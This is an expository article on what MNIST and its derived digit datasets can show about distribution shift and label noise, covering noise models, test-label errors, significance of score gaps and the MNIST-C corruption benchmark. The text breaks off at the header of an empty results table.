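# What small handwritten-digit benchmarks can show about distribution shift and label noise

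## The digit benchmarks and the terms used to study them

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small pictures of handwritten digits, each labeled from 0 to 9. For nearly three decades, researchers have used it to train and test image classifiers, which are programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Burges, Cortes and LeCun assembled it from handwriting samples held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its name stands for "Modified NIST". They created it in 1994 and released it in 1998, according to *Cold Case* (2019), a study of the dataset's origins.

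The best current systems make almost no errors on MNIST, so it no longer measures progress in computer vision. Researchers still use it, and the many datasets derived from it, because experiments on them take little compute. They use these datasets to study distribution shift, where the test data differ from the training data, and label noise, where some of the labels are wrong.

### The dataset and its relatives

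The standard version of MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images (Hardt and Recht, 2021, *Patterns, predictions, and actions*). Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, so a classifier receives 784 numbers and returns a score for each of the ten digits.

Training is quick at these sizes. The whole training set comes to about 47 million pixel values, which fit easily in any laptop's memory. A plain neural network with one hidden layer of 300 units has about 238,000 weights, and one pass over the training set takes very roughly 86 billion arithmetic operations. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, reports that AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1995 considered a workstation with 5 million operations per second state of the art. That machine would have needed nearly five hours for a pass that takes a present-day laptop about a second. *Scaling Down Deep Learning with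 MNIST-1D* (Greydanus, 2020) reports that a strong MNIST classifier takes a few dozen lines of code and less than a minute of training. A researcher can therefore repeat an experiment hundreds of times in a day, with a different noise level or random seed each time.

Several datasets reuse the digits or the format:

- QMNIST restores the 50,000 test images that the standard version leaves out.
- EMNIST adds handwritten letters.
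- MNIST-C applies fifteen corruptions, such as blur and fog, to the images.
- Rotated MNIST turns the digits through several fixed angles.
- Colored MNIST tints the digits so that colour predicts the label in training and misleads in testing.
- Noisy-label versions keep the images and replace a chosen share of the training labels.
- MNIST-1D, which Greydanus built, replaces images with synthetic sequences of 40 points that vaguely trace digits, 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing.
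- Fashion-MNIST has no digits at all: Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, kept the image size and the split and substituted pictures of clothes, shoes and bags.

Researchers also pair MNIST with digit collections from other sources. One is the US Postal Service set, which has 9,298 images. Hardt and Recht call it a fair bit harder than MNIST because people cannot read some of its digits.

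### Training, and what the test score estimates

Nearly all the experiments on these datasets start from the same training method, empirical risk minimization (ERM). Write $f$ for the classifier, $(x_i, y_i)$ for the $i$-th training image and its label, and $\ell$ for a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. ERM picks the $f$ that minimizes the average loss over all $n$ training examples, pooled together:

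$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

For neural networks, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. Hardt and Recht trace the use of this idea in pattern classification to the 1961 dissertation of Bill Highleyman, who had also collected an early set of handwritten characters on punch cards.

The formula uses the recorded label, whether or not it is correct. If someone has labelled a 7 as a 1, ERM trains the network to call it a 1. A large enough network can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, which is called interpolating the data.

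Test accuracy is a similar average over images not used in training. It estimates accuracy on future images only if they come from the same distribution as the test set. In-distribution accuracy is measured on fresh data from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution accuracy on data from a different distribution. Most shift experiments on digits measure the difference between the two.

### Types of distribution shift

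Let $p(x, y)$ be the probability of drawing image $x$ together with label $y$. This joint distribution factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that models students' learning, uses the factors to sort shifts into types.

Covariate shift changes $p(x)$, the distribution of images, but leaves $p(y \mid x)$ unchanged. For example, a model may be trained on crisp scans and tested on blurred ones, but a blurred 3 is still a 3. Programmed corruptions are meant to produce this kind of shift, but someone has to check that they preserve the labels. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, so a rotation benchmark has to limit its angles or accept some ambiguity.

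Label shift changes $p(y)$, how often each digit occurs, but not $p(x \mid y)$, how people write each digit. For example, MNIST has roughly equal numbers of each digit, whereas the first digits of invoice totals contain far more 1s than 9s. If a scrawl fits 1 and 7 equally well, the chance that it is a 1 is 50 percent when the two digits are equally common and 75 percent when 1s are three times as common as 7s. Label shift can therefore change $p(y \mid x)$ too, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) rightly calls the difference between covariate and label shift subtle.

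Concept shift changes $p(y \mid x)$ while $p(x)$ stays fixed, so the same image now has a different correct label. For example, many Europeans write a 1 with a long upstroke that an American reader may take for a 7. A model trained on labels from one convention will misclassify those strokes for users of the other, and more training images labelled the old way will not fix this. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* describes this as perhaps the hardest type of shift to adapt to, since $p(y \mid x)$ is what a classifier estimates.

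Real shifts rarely fit just one of these types. Digits collected at a new post office may be written with different pens and also occur in different proportions. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, calls covariate and label shift the most popular assumptions, notes the criticism that neither is enough on its own for common tasks, and analyses a type of shift that combines them. A digit benchmark with programmed shifts has the advantage that its maker knows which factor changed.

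Some benchmarks supply training data from several sources whose distributions differ in a known way. Each source is called an environment, or domain. In Rotated MNIST, for example, each rotation angle is an environment. Researchers can use environments to look for spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and the label that hold in the training data but may not hold elsewhere, such as the link between color and label in Colored MNIST.

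### Types of label noise

The same notation can describe wrong labels. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats the label of a given image as random, which allows for labeling errors. If the training labels contain errors and the test labels do not, $p(y \mid x)$ differs between the two sets. Label noise confined to training is therefore a concept shift, though researchers usually study it under its own name and with its own methods.

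The simplest noise models assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a survey, describe such noise by a transition matrix $T$, whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an image of true class $i$ receives label $j$. Take three classes, the digits 1, 7 and 9, in that order for both rows and columns. Two possible matrices are

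$$T_{\text{sym}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.70 & 0.15 & 0.15 \\ 0.15 & 0.70 & 0.15 \\ 0.15 & 0.15 & 0.70 \end{pmatrix} \qquad T_{\text{class}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.90 & 0.10 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.70 & 0.05 \\ 0 & 0.10 & 0.90 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every row sums to 1, and the diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label. The left-hand matrix describes symmetric noise with a noise rate of 30 percent. Each true label is kept with probability 0.70, and errors are spread evenly over the other classes. For symmetric noise with rate $\tau$ and $c$ classes, the diagonal entries are $1-\tau$ and all others are $\tau/(c-1)$. The right-hand matrix describes class-dependent, or asymmetric, noise. In this example, labellers often mistake a 7 for a 1, seldom mistake it for a 9, and never confuse 1 with 9. With equal numbers of each digit, the overall noise rate is the average of the three digits' error rates, 0.10,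 0.30 and 0.10, or about 17 percent. Song and colleagues use the term "pair noise" for a stricter form in which all the errors for a class go to one other class.

The pattern of label errors matters as much as their rate. With ten classes, the true label remains the most likely label for each digit up to a noise rate of 90 percent if the noise is symmetric, but only up to 50 percent if it is pair noise. A method that withstands 60 percent symmetric noise may therefore fail under 60 percent pair noise because of the labels rather than the network.

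Under instance-dependent noise, the probability that an image $x$ of class $i$ gets the label $j$ depends on the image itself and is written $T_{ij}(x)$. For example, a 7 with a barely visible top bar gets the label 1 far more often than a clearly written 7 does. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes this type as the better model of real annotation errors, which seems right, since people err mostly on hard cases. It is also harder to specify, because a researcher has to decide which images are hard. Song and colleagues found in 2020 that most existing algorithms dealt with noise that does not depend on the image. They cite estimates that 8.0 to 38.5 percent of labels in real-world datasets are wrong.

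Two conventions vary between papers and can mislead a reader. *CTRL* (2022), a paper on finding label errors, swaps the matrix indices, so its columns sum to 1 instead of its rows, as they do above. The noise rate can also mean either the share of labels redrawn or the share that end up wrong. If an experimenter redraws 40 percent of MNIST's labels at random from all ten classes, one in ten of the redrawn labels will match the true label, so only 36 percent of all labels end up wrong.

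### Four kinds of claim

Experimenters can control the shifts and noise in a digit benchmark, but deciding what the scores show is harder. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat a benchmark score as a measurement that supports a conclusion only when combined with further assumptions, and they argue that bolder conclusions need stronger assumptions. Researchers who use digit benchmarks make roughly four kinds of claims: that an effect can occur, why it occurs, how large it is, and which method is best.

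One sound experiment is enough to show that an effect can occur. The test images must be independent draws from the distribution in question, there must be enough of them, and they must not have been used to build the model. MNIST has 10,000 test images, which give a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points for a model that is 99 percent accurate. Several training runs with different random seeds guard against a fluke. The result doesn't need to transfer to other data, because it serves only as a counterexample. For example, one digit classifier that is accurate in-distribution but fails on blurred images disproves the claim that high in-distribution accuracy guarantees high accuracy on blurred images.

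Testing an explanation requires an intervention, which means changing the suspected cause, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the effect goes away. Greydanus did this with MNIST-1D. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position, reached 94 percent accuracy, against 68 percent for a fully connected network. He then shuffled the points of every sequence, which destroys local patterns but keeps the values. The convolutional network fell to 56 percent, while the fully connected one stayed at 68. This is good evidence that the convolutional network's advantage came from local structure in the data. Extending the explanation to deep networks in general would require repeating the intervention on larger datasets and models, where other causes may matter.

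Toy datasets are least useful for estimating the size of an effect. A finding such as "blur lowers accuracy by 20 points" applies to one blur, one network and one set of images, and a broader claim needs samples from the wider world. Even a close copy of a benchmark can give different results. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Recht and colleagues re-created ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, by following the original collection procedure. Established models scored 11 to 14 percent worse on the copy, though their ranking did not change.

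That stable order is encouraging for claims about which method is best. Hardt argues in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that rankings carry over from one dataset to another much better than accuracies do. He points out that popular models rank in much the same order even on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour pictures in ten classes, as they do on ImageNet. But a ranking needs gaps large enough to tell the methods apart, and every method must get equal tuning effort and the same model selection rule (the data used to choose settings and stopping points). The ranking also needs to be confirmed on other datasets.

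Accuracy gaps between methods on MNIST are often too small to show which method is better. Xiao and colleagues ran the same classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Among support vector machines, an older family of classifiers, the best one with a polynomial kernel reached 97.8 percent on MNIST, and the best one with a radial kernel reached 97.3. On Fashion-MNIST the order reversed, with 89.1 percent for the polynomial kernel and 89.7 for the radial kernel. Greydanus saw a similar change in ranking with an activation function, the nonlinear step inside a network, that he optimized on MNIST-1D. It clearly outperformed the standard choices there but ranked in the middle on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

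### The dispute over MNIST's worth

The most common complaint about MNIST is that it is too easy. Hardt and Recht reproduce a leaderboard from February 1999 on which test error ranged from 12.0 percent for a linear classifier to 0.7 percent for the best convolutional system. They write that a wide range of convolutional networks now gets below 0.5 percent without difficulty, and that the best models miss only a few pathological images. Freiesleben and Zezulka put the accuracy of current methods at about 99.87 percent, or about 13 errors in 10,000 images.

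Xiao (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, the post that announced the dataset, proposed retiring MNIST because it was too easy, overused and unrepresentative of modern computer vision. He cited a demonstration that a single pixel separates most pairs of digits fairly well, and an appeal by the deep-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow for people to move on from MNIST. *Dive into Deep Learning* argues that such a clean dataset skewed the field towards algorithms that exploit clean data, which, if true, makes MNIST an awkward choice for studying noise.

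Greydanus gives the fullest defense of small benchmarks. He compares MNIST to the fruit fly, which geneticists study because it breeds in days, and lists dropout, the Adam optimizer and generative adversarial networks among the ideas that began as MNIST experiments. He argues that small datasets let researchers isolate a mechanism before anyone spends heavily on larger experiments. He also values generated datasets because the experimenter can vary noise, translation and padding one at a time.

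He concedes, however, that MNIST has major weaknesses. It separates kinds of model poorly (logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, already reaches 94 percent accuracy), it is large for a toy dataset, and it is hard to modify smoothly. He proposed a new dataset to address these problems, so he is defending small-scale research more than MNIST itself. MNIST-C and Colored MNIST partly address the last weakness because their changes are programmed, but they still use MNIST's handwriting.

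To some extent the two camps have different claims in mind. The ease of a benchmark is a serious defect when researchers use it to compare methods, but a much smaller one when they use it to provide a counterexample. It could still undermine an explanation if networks classify digits in ways that would not work on harder images. Xiao quotes a saying among researchers, "If it doesn't work on MNIST, it won't work at all", and the rejoinder that what works on MNIST may fail elsewhere. The rejoinder is right, but the saying is less certain than it sounds, because a method that helps only on hard data would show no benefit on MNIST.

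## Shift and wrong labels inside MNIST itself

The original MNIST dataset is nearly clean, and experimenters who add a shift or label noise to it usually treat it as a clean baseline. But its training and test digits differ slightly, some of its test labels are wrong, and its test set is small enough that chance alone can move a score by a tenth of a percentage point. These defects matter most when researchers compare methods whose scores are close to perfect.

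### How the makers mixed two groups of writers

MNIST was created because of a distribution shift between the training and test sets of handwritten digits that NIST had released. US Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits, and 500 high-school students wrote the test digits. *The MNIST Database*, the web page where LeCun, Cortes and Burges published the data, describes the employees' digits as much cleaner and easier to recognize. Systems that misread fewer than 1 percent of the employees' digits misread about 10 percent of the students' digits.

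The two groups' digits probably differed in more than neatness. Students crossed their sevens more often. The software that cut single digits out of the employees' forms was also an older version that failed more often, so the hardest digits may never have entered the training set. NIST and the Census Bureau sponsored a comparison of recognition systems in this period. The report on it, *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992), gave potential buyers only one recommendation, which was to test any system thoroughly on data from their own application.

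To compare learning methods without this shift, LeCun and his co-authors mixed the two sources. They argued that the result of an experiment should not depend on which samples are used for training and which for testing. They put the digits of 250 students into a new training set and those of the other 250 into a new test set, nearly 30,000 digits each, then added digits from Census Bureau employees to bring each set to 60,000. No writer appears in both sets, so the test score measures accuracy on new people from the same two groups. They released only 10,000 of the test images, about half from each group.

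According to the MNIST page, the employees' cleaner digits are in the first half of the released test set. But Yadav and Bottou, in *Cold Case*, traced each image to its source and found that students wrote the first 5,001 test images and employees wrote the other 4,999. A researcher who saves time by testing on only the first few thousand images therefore gets the harder ones. Yadav and Bottou also found that only 48 employees wrote those 4,999 digits, so that half of the test set is a narrow sample of handwriting.

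### A shift detector applied to the official split

Mixing the sources removed most of the shift, but not all of it. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, built a procedure to detect shifts and ran it on the official splits of several datasets, MNIST among them. It needs labelled images from the original distribution and unlabelled images from the new one. It then tests whether both could have come from the same $p(x)$:

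1. Compress each image to a few numbers, because statistical tests lose power on hundreds of pixels. The compression that worked best overall was an ordinary classifier trained on the original data, which turns each image into ten scores, one per digit.
2. Compare the two sets of images on each score separately with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let $F_p(z)$ and $F_q(z)$ be the shares of original and new images whose score is at most $z$. The test statistic is the largest gap between them, $Z = \sup_z |F_p(z) - F_q(z)|$. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two distributions were identical.
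3. Correct for the number of tests. Ten independent tests at the 5 percent level would give a false alarm about 40 percent of the time. The Bonferroni correction therefore divides the level by the number of tests $K$, and the procedure reports a shift only if the smallest p-value is below $0.05/K$, here 0.005.
4. Train a second classifier to tell original images from new ones. The images that it most confidently calls new show what has changed.
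5. Obtain true labels for those images and measure the original classifier's accuracy on them. If it is much lower than on the original data, the shift is harmful.

Rabanser and his co-authors first tried the procedure on shifts they had introduced into MNIST and CIFAR-10. Using the classifier's scores, they detected 47 percent of the shifts from 100 test images and 79 percent from 10,000. With raw pixels, the figures were 36 and 72 percent. Weaker shifts were harder to detect. From 10,000 images, they detected heavy random noise every time but faint noise only 10 percent of the time. Failing to detect a shift is therefore weak evidence that two datasets match.

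A shift was detected between the training and test sets of the official MNIST split. Many of the most anomalous images were sixes. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centred. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison of the two sets of sixes, this time on the pixels themselves, gave a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$ against a threshold of $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$, which is roughly 0.05 divided by the 784 pixels. The digit 6 was chosen after the anomalous images had been seen, but allowing for ten possible digits would raise the p-value only to about $3 \times 10^{-9}$. The harm check found no harm, and according to the paper, the difference does not look significant to the human eye.

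A tiny p-value shows that a difference is unlikely to be chance, not that it is large. With thousands of sixes to compare, a slight change of slant is enough to produce one. The test also treats the images as independent draws, but they aren't, because each of the 48 employees contributed about 104 test digits, probably including around ten sixes. A few people with unusual sixes could account for much of the difference, though Rabanser and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the makers of MNIST mixed the digits properly, and the remaining shift comes from having so few writers.

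### The 50,000 recovered test digits

Researchers have also worried that the test set is overused. For 25 years they have published the methods that scored best on the same 10,000 images, and some of those methods may have scored best because they fit quirks of those images. The best check is to test on unused digits from the same source, such as the 50,000 test digits that MNIST's creators held back, but those files were lost.

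Yadav and Bottou rebuilt MNIST from NIST's original scans, using a two-paragraph description published in 1994 and a resampling routine that survived in old software. Their first version behaved like MNIST in experiments, but they could not reliably match its images to the originals. They found that the lightest zero in their set corresponded to the lightest zero in MNIST, and adjusted the centring and resampling until the grey pixels along the edges of the two images agreed. An algorithm then paired every rebuilt training image with an original, and the worst matches revealed the remaining mistakes. One extra zero in their version was a duplicate that MNIST's makers had noticed and removed.

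The reconstruction was tuned on training images only. In its final version, called QMNIST, 147 of the 60,000 training images are one pixel out of place. LeNet-5, a convolutional network from the 1990s, misclassified 0.82 percent of the official test images and 0.81 percent of their reconstructions. Flaws in the reconstruction are therefore unlikely to explain a larger difference on the recovered digits.

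The table gives error rates in percent, with 95 percent intervals, for ten classifiers trained on MNIST. The four TFKR models are entries from an online MNIST challenge.

| Classifier | Official 10,000 | Recovered 50,000 | Rank, official | Rank, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFKR-a (three networks combined) | 0.24 ± 0.10 | 0.32 ± 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37 ± 0.12 | 0.53 ± 0.06 | 2 | 3 |
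| ResNet-18 | 0.41 ± 0.13 | 0.51 ± 0.06 | 3 | 2 |
| TFKR-c | 0.46 ± 0.14 | 0.56 ± 0.07 | 4 | 4 |
| TFKR-d | 0.58 ± 0.15 | 0.69 ± 0.07 | 5 | 5 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82 ± 0.2 | 1.08 ± 0.1 | 6 | 7 |
| TFKR-b | 0.86 ± 0.18 | 0.97 ± 0.09 | 7 | 6 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47 ± 0.24 | 1.80 ± 0.12 | 8 | 8 |
| Fully connected network, 800 hidden units | 1.61 ± 0.25 | 2.02 ± 0.13 | 9 | 9 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 3 | 2.95 ± 0.34 | 3.19 ± 0.16 | 10 | 10 |

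Every classifier does worse on the recovered digits. The relative increase in error rate is 8 percent for nearest neighbours and 43 percent for VGG-11. The ranking hardly changes, with 43 of the 45 pairs of classifiers keeping their order. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 change places, as do LeNet-5 and TFKR-b, but in both cases the two models' error counts on the official test set differ by only four images.

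Yadav and Bottou conclude that the damage from reusing the test set is real but far less severe than feared. As Recht and colleagues had found for ImageNet, scores change but the ranking of classifiers holds. The ranking result is convincing. The cause of the higher error rates is less clear, because even nearest neighbours, which has little to tune, does worse. All ten classifiers were scored on the same 10,000 official test images, so if those images are slightly easy, all ten scores benefit. The two intervals overlap for every classifier except the fully connected network.

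### Wrong labels in the test set

MNIST's labels come from the writing process, as *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) points out, so the makers did not need annotators to identify the digits in finished images. This removes the usual source of labelling errors, but a person can still write the wrong digit, or write the right one so badly that it looks like another.

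Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, counted such cases in ten widely used datasets. Checking every label by hand would have been too expensive, so they used confident learning to pick candidates. For MNIST, they trained a small convolutional network on the training set, then fine-tuned it on rotating parts of the test set so that it never made a prediction for an image whose label it had just learned. From these predictions they estimated how often each combination of recorded and true label occurs, which gave an estimate of 100 errors for MNIST. They then took the 100 images with the lowest margin, which is the probability the network gives to the recorded label minus the highest probability it gives to any other label.

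Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at each candidate. They saw clear examples of the recorded digit and of the network's alternative, and chose one, both or neither. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it. By this rule, 15 of the 100 recorded labels were wrong. For ten of the 15, a majority chose the network's alternative. For three, a majority chose neither digit, and for two there was no majority.

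Fifteen errors in 10,000 is a rate of 0.15 percent, the lowest of the ten datasets. The same procedure found 0.54 percent in CIFAR-10, 5.83 percent in ImageNet's validation set and an estimated 10.12 percent in QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. The average across the ten was at least 3.3 percent. *Confident Learning* (2019) reports that MNIST's training set has errors too, some of them blatant. These error rates are far below the noise rates experimenters add on purpose.

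The count of 15 is a lower bound, since nobody in the study checked the 9,900 images the method did not flag. On ImageNet, the researchers had experts review a sample of unflagged images and judged 16 percent of them mislabelled, which raised the estimated error rate from 6 to about 20 percent. That correction doesn't carry over directly to MNIST, which has only ten classes and no images with several objects.

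Some handwritten digits can't be identified from the image alone. Keysers (2007), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, shows test images in which a 3 can't be told from a 5, or a 4 from a 9. He adds that people might prefer a classifier that disagrees with the recorded label on one of these images. A result in *APAC* (2015) is consistent with this: its network misclassified 23 test images, but for 22 of them the recorded label was its second-ranked prediction.

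Wrong test labels could change which model looks best. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models and found the overall ranking largely unchanged after they corrected the labels. On the mislabelled images alone, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th when they scored it against the corrected labels, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. They suggest that large models learn the systematic mistakes in the labels. Part of the reversal may come from how they chose the images, because a ResNet-50 both flagged them and proposed the corrections, which could favour similar networks. They estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on the corrected labels if mislabelled images made up about 9 percent of the test set instead of 2.9 percent.

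### How large a gap has to be

Even with correct labels, a test score has a sampling error. Suppose a classifier misreads 30 of the 10,000 test images, an error rate $\hat{e}$ of 0.3 percent. The usual 95 percent interval is

$$\hat{e} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{e}(1-\hat{e})}{n}} = 0.003 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.003 \times 0.997}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.003 \pm 0.0011$$

or 0.3 percent plus or minus 0.11 percentage points. On another 10,000 digits from the same source, a classifier whose true error rate is 0.3 percent could easily make 20 errors or 40. The formula assumes independent images, so the small number of writers may make the true interval wider. Yadav and Bottou expect little trouble from this, because the employees' clean digits contribute few of the errors. Using all 60,000 QMNIST test digits would shrink the interval to about 0.04 points either way.

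The gaps between leading methods are smaller than this. *MNIST-NET10* (2020) lists the four best combinations of networks at the time, with error rates of 0.21, 0.19, 0.17 and 0.13 percent. Successive entries differ by two, two and four images. The intervals for the best (about 0.06 to 0.20 percent) and the fourth-best (about 0.12 to 0.30 percent) overlap.

Overlapping intervals do not settle the matter, though, because all the methods took the same test. If two classifiers fail on mostly the same images, the luck of the draw affects both alike and largely cancels out. Let $n_{12}$ be the number of images that only classifier 1 gets wrong, and $n_{21}$ the number that only classifier 2 gets wrong. Yadav and Bottou give the condition for calling classifier 1 worse with 95 percent confidence as

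$$n_{12} - n_{21} \geq 1.7\sqrt{n_{12} + n_{21}}$$

They note that four extra errors can be enough. This holds only if classifier 2 makes no errors that classifier 1 avoids, since then $4 \geq 1.7\sqrt{4} = 3.4$. If classifier 1 alone makes five errors and classifier 2 alone makes one, the difference is still four, but the threshold is 4.2. The formula is also an approximation, and it sets the threshold too low at such small counts. If the two classifiers were equally good, all four disagreements would go against classifier 1 with probability 1/16, or 6 percent, so an exact test at the 5 percent level needs at least five. None of the gaps between neighbours on the list could pass that test.

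Pairing works much better for larger differences. In an example from *Cold Case*, one classifier makes 200 errors and another makes 170. The first alone is wrong on 40 examples ($n_{12}$), and the second alone is wrong on 10 ($n_{21}$). The conclusion that the first is worse would hold even after correcting for more than 4,500 such comparisons. By contrast, correcting for only 50 experiments already widens the interval for the first classifier's error rate to 2 percent plus or minus 0.5 points. *Cold Case* uses this difference to explain why rankings on MNIST have held up better than the scores.

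Keysers applied the same idea to four leading systems of his day by resampling the test set at random many times and counting how often one system beat another. A system with 0.54 percent errors beat one with 0.56 percent in only 58 percent of the resampled sets. The best system, with 0.42 percent errors, beat the first in 92 percent of them and the second in 96 percent. Of these three gaps, only the largest, 14 images, was significant at the 5 percent level.

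Choosing models by their test score adds a bias that none of these formulas remove. Keysers warned about this, noting that MNIST has no separate development set for tuning. An, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition*, reached 99.91 percent, or nine errors, by combining the votes of several networks. They saved each network when its test accuracy peaked, and for the final result they picked the groups of networks with the best test accuracy. Groups picked at random averaged 99.81 percent, about 19 errors. Within one training run, the accuracy of their best single design typically moved between 99.59 and 99.77 percent after the 50th pass over the data. That 18-error range is more than twice the gap between the first and fourth methods on the *MNIST-NET10* list.

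The network ensemble's nine errors are also fewer than the number of wrong labels. A reader who agreed with the Mechanical Turk workers on every image would disagree with 15 recorded labels and score 99.85 percent. Even counting only the ten labels that the workers could correct, the reader would score 99.90 percent, still below the ensemble's score. With only nine errors, the ensemble must agree with the recorded label on at least six of the 15 images where most workers did not. Below about 0.15 percent error, a better score on MNIST does not necessarily mean reading digits more accurately.

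Larger benchmarks have begun to show the same problem. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of vision benchmarks that include ImageNet images, found that 42 to 48 percent of the five most accurate models' errors were on images flagged as mislabelled.

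## MNIST-C: accuracy under fifteen image corruptions

*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) makes MNIST's nearly solved test harder without changing the labels. It applies fifteen programmed corruptions, such as blur, fog and rotation, to the 10,000 test images, creating a new test set for each corruption. A researcher trains a classifier on ordinary MNIST and measures how much accuracy it loses on each set. The design follows ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, which corrupt photographs in a similar way. Mu and Gilmer wanted a smaller counterpart for prototyping, when quick iteration matters most.

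### How Mu and Gilmer chose the corruptions

They started with 31 corruptions from earlier work on robustness and image processing, and kept these:

- Noise and blur: shot noise (the random grain of a photograph taken in low light), impulse noise (scattered pixels turned black or white), glass blur (neighbouring pixels shuffled, as if behind frosted glass) and motion blur.
- Geometry: shear, scaling, rotation and translation, which shifts the digit within the frame.
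- Light and weather: brightness and fog.
- Marks on the image: spatter, a dotted line, a zigzag, and a stripe down the centre in which black and white swap.
- Canny edges, which replaces the digit with the outlines that a standard edge detector finds.

Mu and Gilmer give four criteria for choosing the corruptions. The first is non-triviality, which means a corruption must lower the accuracy of various models. The second is semantic invariance, which means a person should still see the same digit. They checked this by looking at many images. They also published random samples of the plain network's mistakes, most of which they judged easy for a person. They describe the networks as far below human performance but report no measured human accuracy, so the size of the gap is unknown.

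The third criterion, realism, requires that a camera, the surroundings or a physical change to the writing could cause the corruption. Canny edges fits this poorly, because Mu and Gilmer class it as a physical modification but people do not normally write digits in outline. To meet the last criterion, breadth, they trained convolutional networks on many combinations of the 31 corruptions and avoided keeping groups of corruptions on which accuracy was very similar.

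Each corruption in MNIST-C has one severity, whereas ImageNet-C has five levels. Mu and Gilmer chose a severity that exposes the weaknesses of convolutional networks but leaves the digit readable. The average drop in accuracy therefore depends partly on that choice, and a slightly stronger blur would have made it larger. Their selection of 15 corruptions from 31 mattered much less, at least for their plain network, which averaged 90.4 percent on all 31 and 90.7 percent on the chosen 15. They give no such comparison for the other networks they tested.

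### Relative mean corruption error

Mean accuracy is the simplest summary of fifteen test results, but it gives the most weight to the corruptions that do the most damage. Mu and Gilmer also report relative mean corruption error (relative mCE), a score from ImageNet-C that compares each classifier with a baseline. Let $E_c^f$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$, $E_{\text{clean}}^f$ its error rate on clean images, and $b$ the baseline classifier. Then

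$$\text{relative CE}_c^f = \frac{E_c^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f}{E_c^b - E_{\text{clean}}^b} \qquad \text{relative mCE}^f = \frac{100}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\text{relative CE}_c^f$$

For each corruption, the score divides the percentage points added to the classifier's error by the points added to the baseline's error. For example, rotation raises the error of one network in the paper from 1.01 to 8.34 percent, or 7.33 points, and the baseline's from 0.78 to 6.27 percent, or 5.49 points, which gives a ratio of 1.34. The score is the average of the fifteen ratios multiplied by 100, so the baseline scores 100, and lower is better.

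Dividing by the baseline puts easy and hard corruptions on a common scale, but it also makes the score very sensitive to corruptions that barely affect the baseline, because the denominator is close to zero. Subtracting the clean error gives a perfect score of zero to a classifier that guesses at random, because it is wrong 90 percent of the time on both clean and corrupted images.

### Results for six networks

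Mu and Gilmer used a small convolutional network, trained in the ordinary way on clean MNIST, as the baseline. They compared it with five networks from research on adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Three of the five had undergone adversarial training. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define this as minimizing the loss on the worst allowed alteration of each image:

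$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $L$ is the loss and $\delta$ is the alteration. The constraint keeps any pixel from changing by more than $\varepsilon$, which is usually 0.3 for MNIST on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so Madry and his co-authors approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss, then moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to its edge. The network then trains on the altered images.

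One of the three networks was trained this way. Wang and Yu trained the other two, one against PGD and one against alterations produced by a generative adversarial network (GAN).

The remaining two models had different architectures. One was a capsule network, which uses small groups of units meant to encode the position and orientation of a digit's parts. The other was ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), a generative model from Schott, Rauber and colleagues' *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018). ABS learns a separate model of what each digit looks like. To classify an image, it searches each of the ten models for the best reconstruction and picks the digit whose model fits the image best.

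The table gives accuracies in percent and lists the corruptions from least to most damaging for the plain network. The mean over the corruptions alone is calculated from the other rows.

| Test images | Plain | ABS | Capsule | Madry | Wang–Yu, PGD | Wang–Yu, GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
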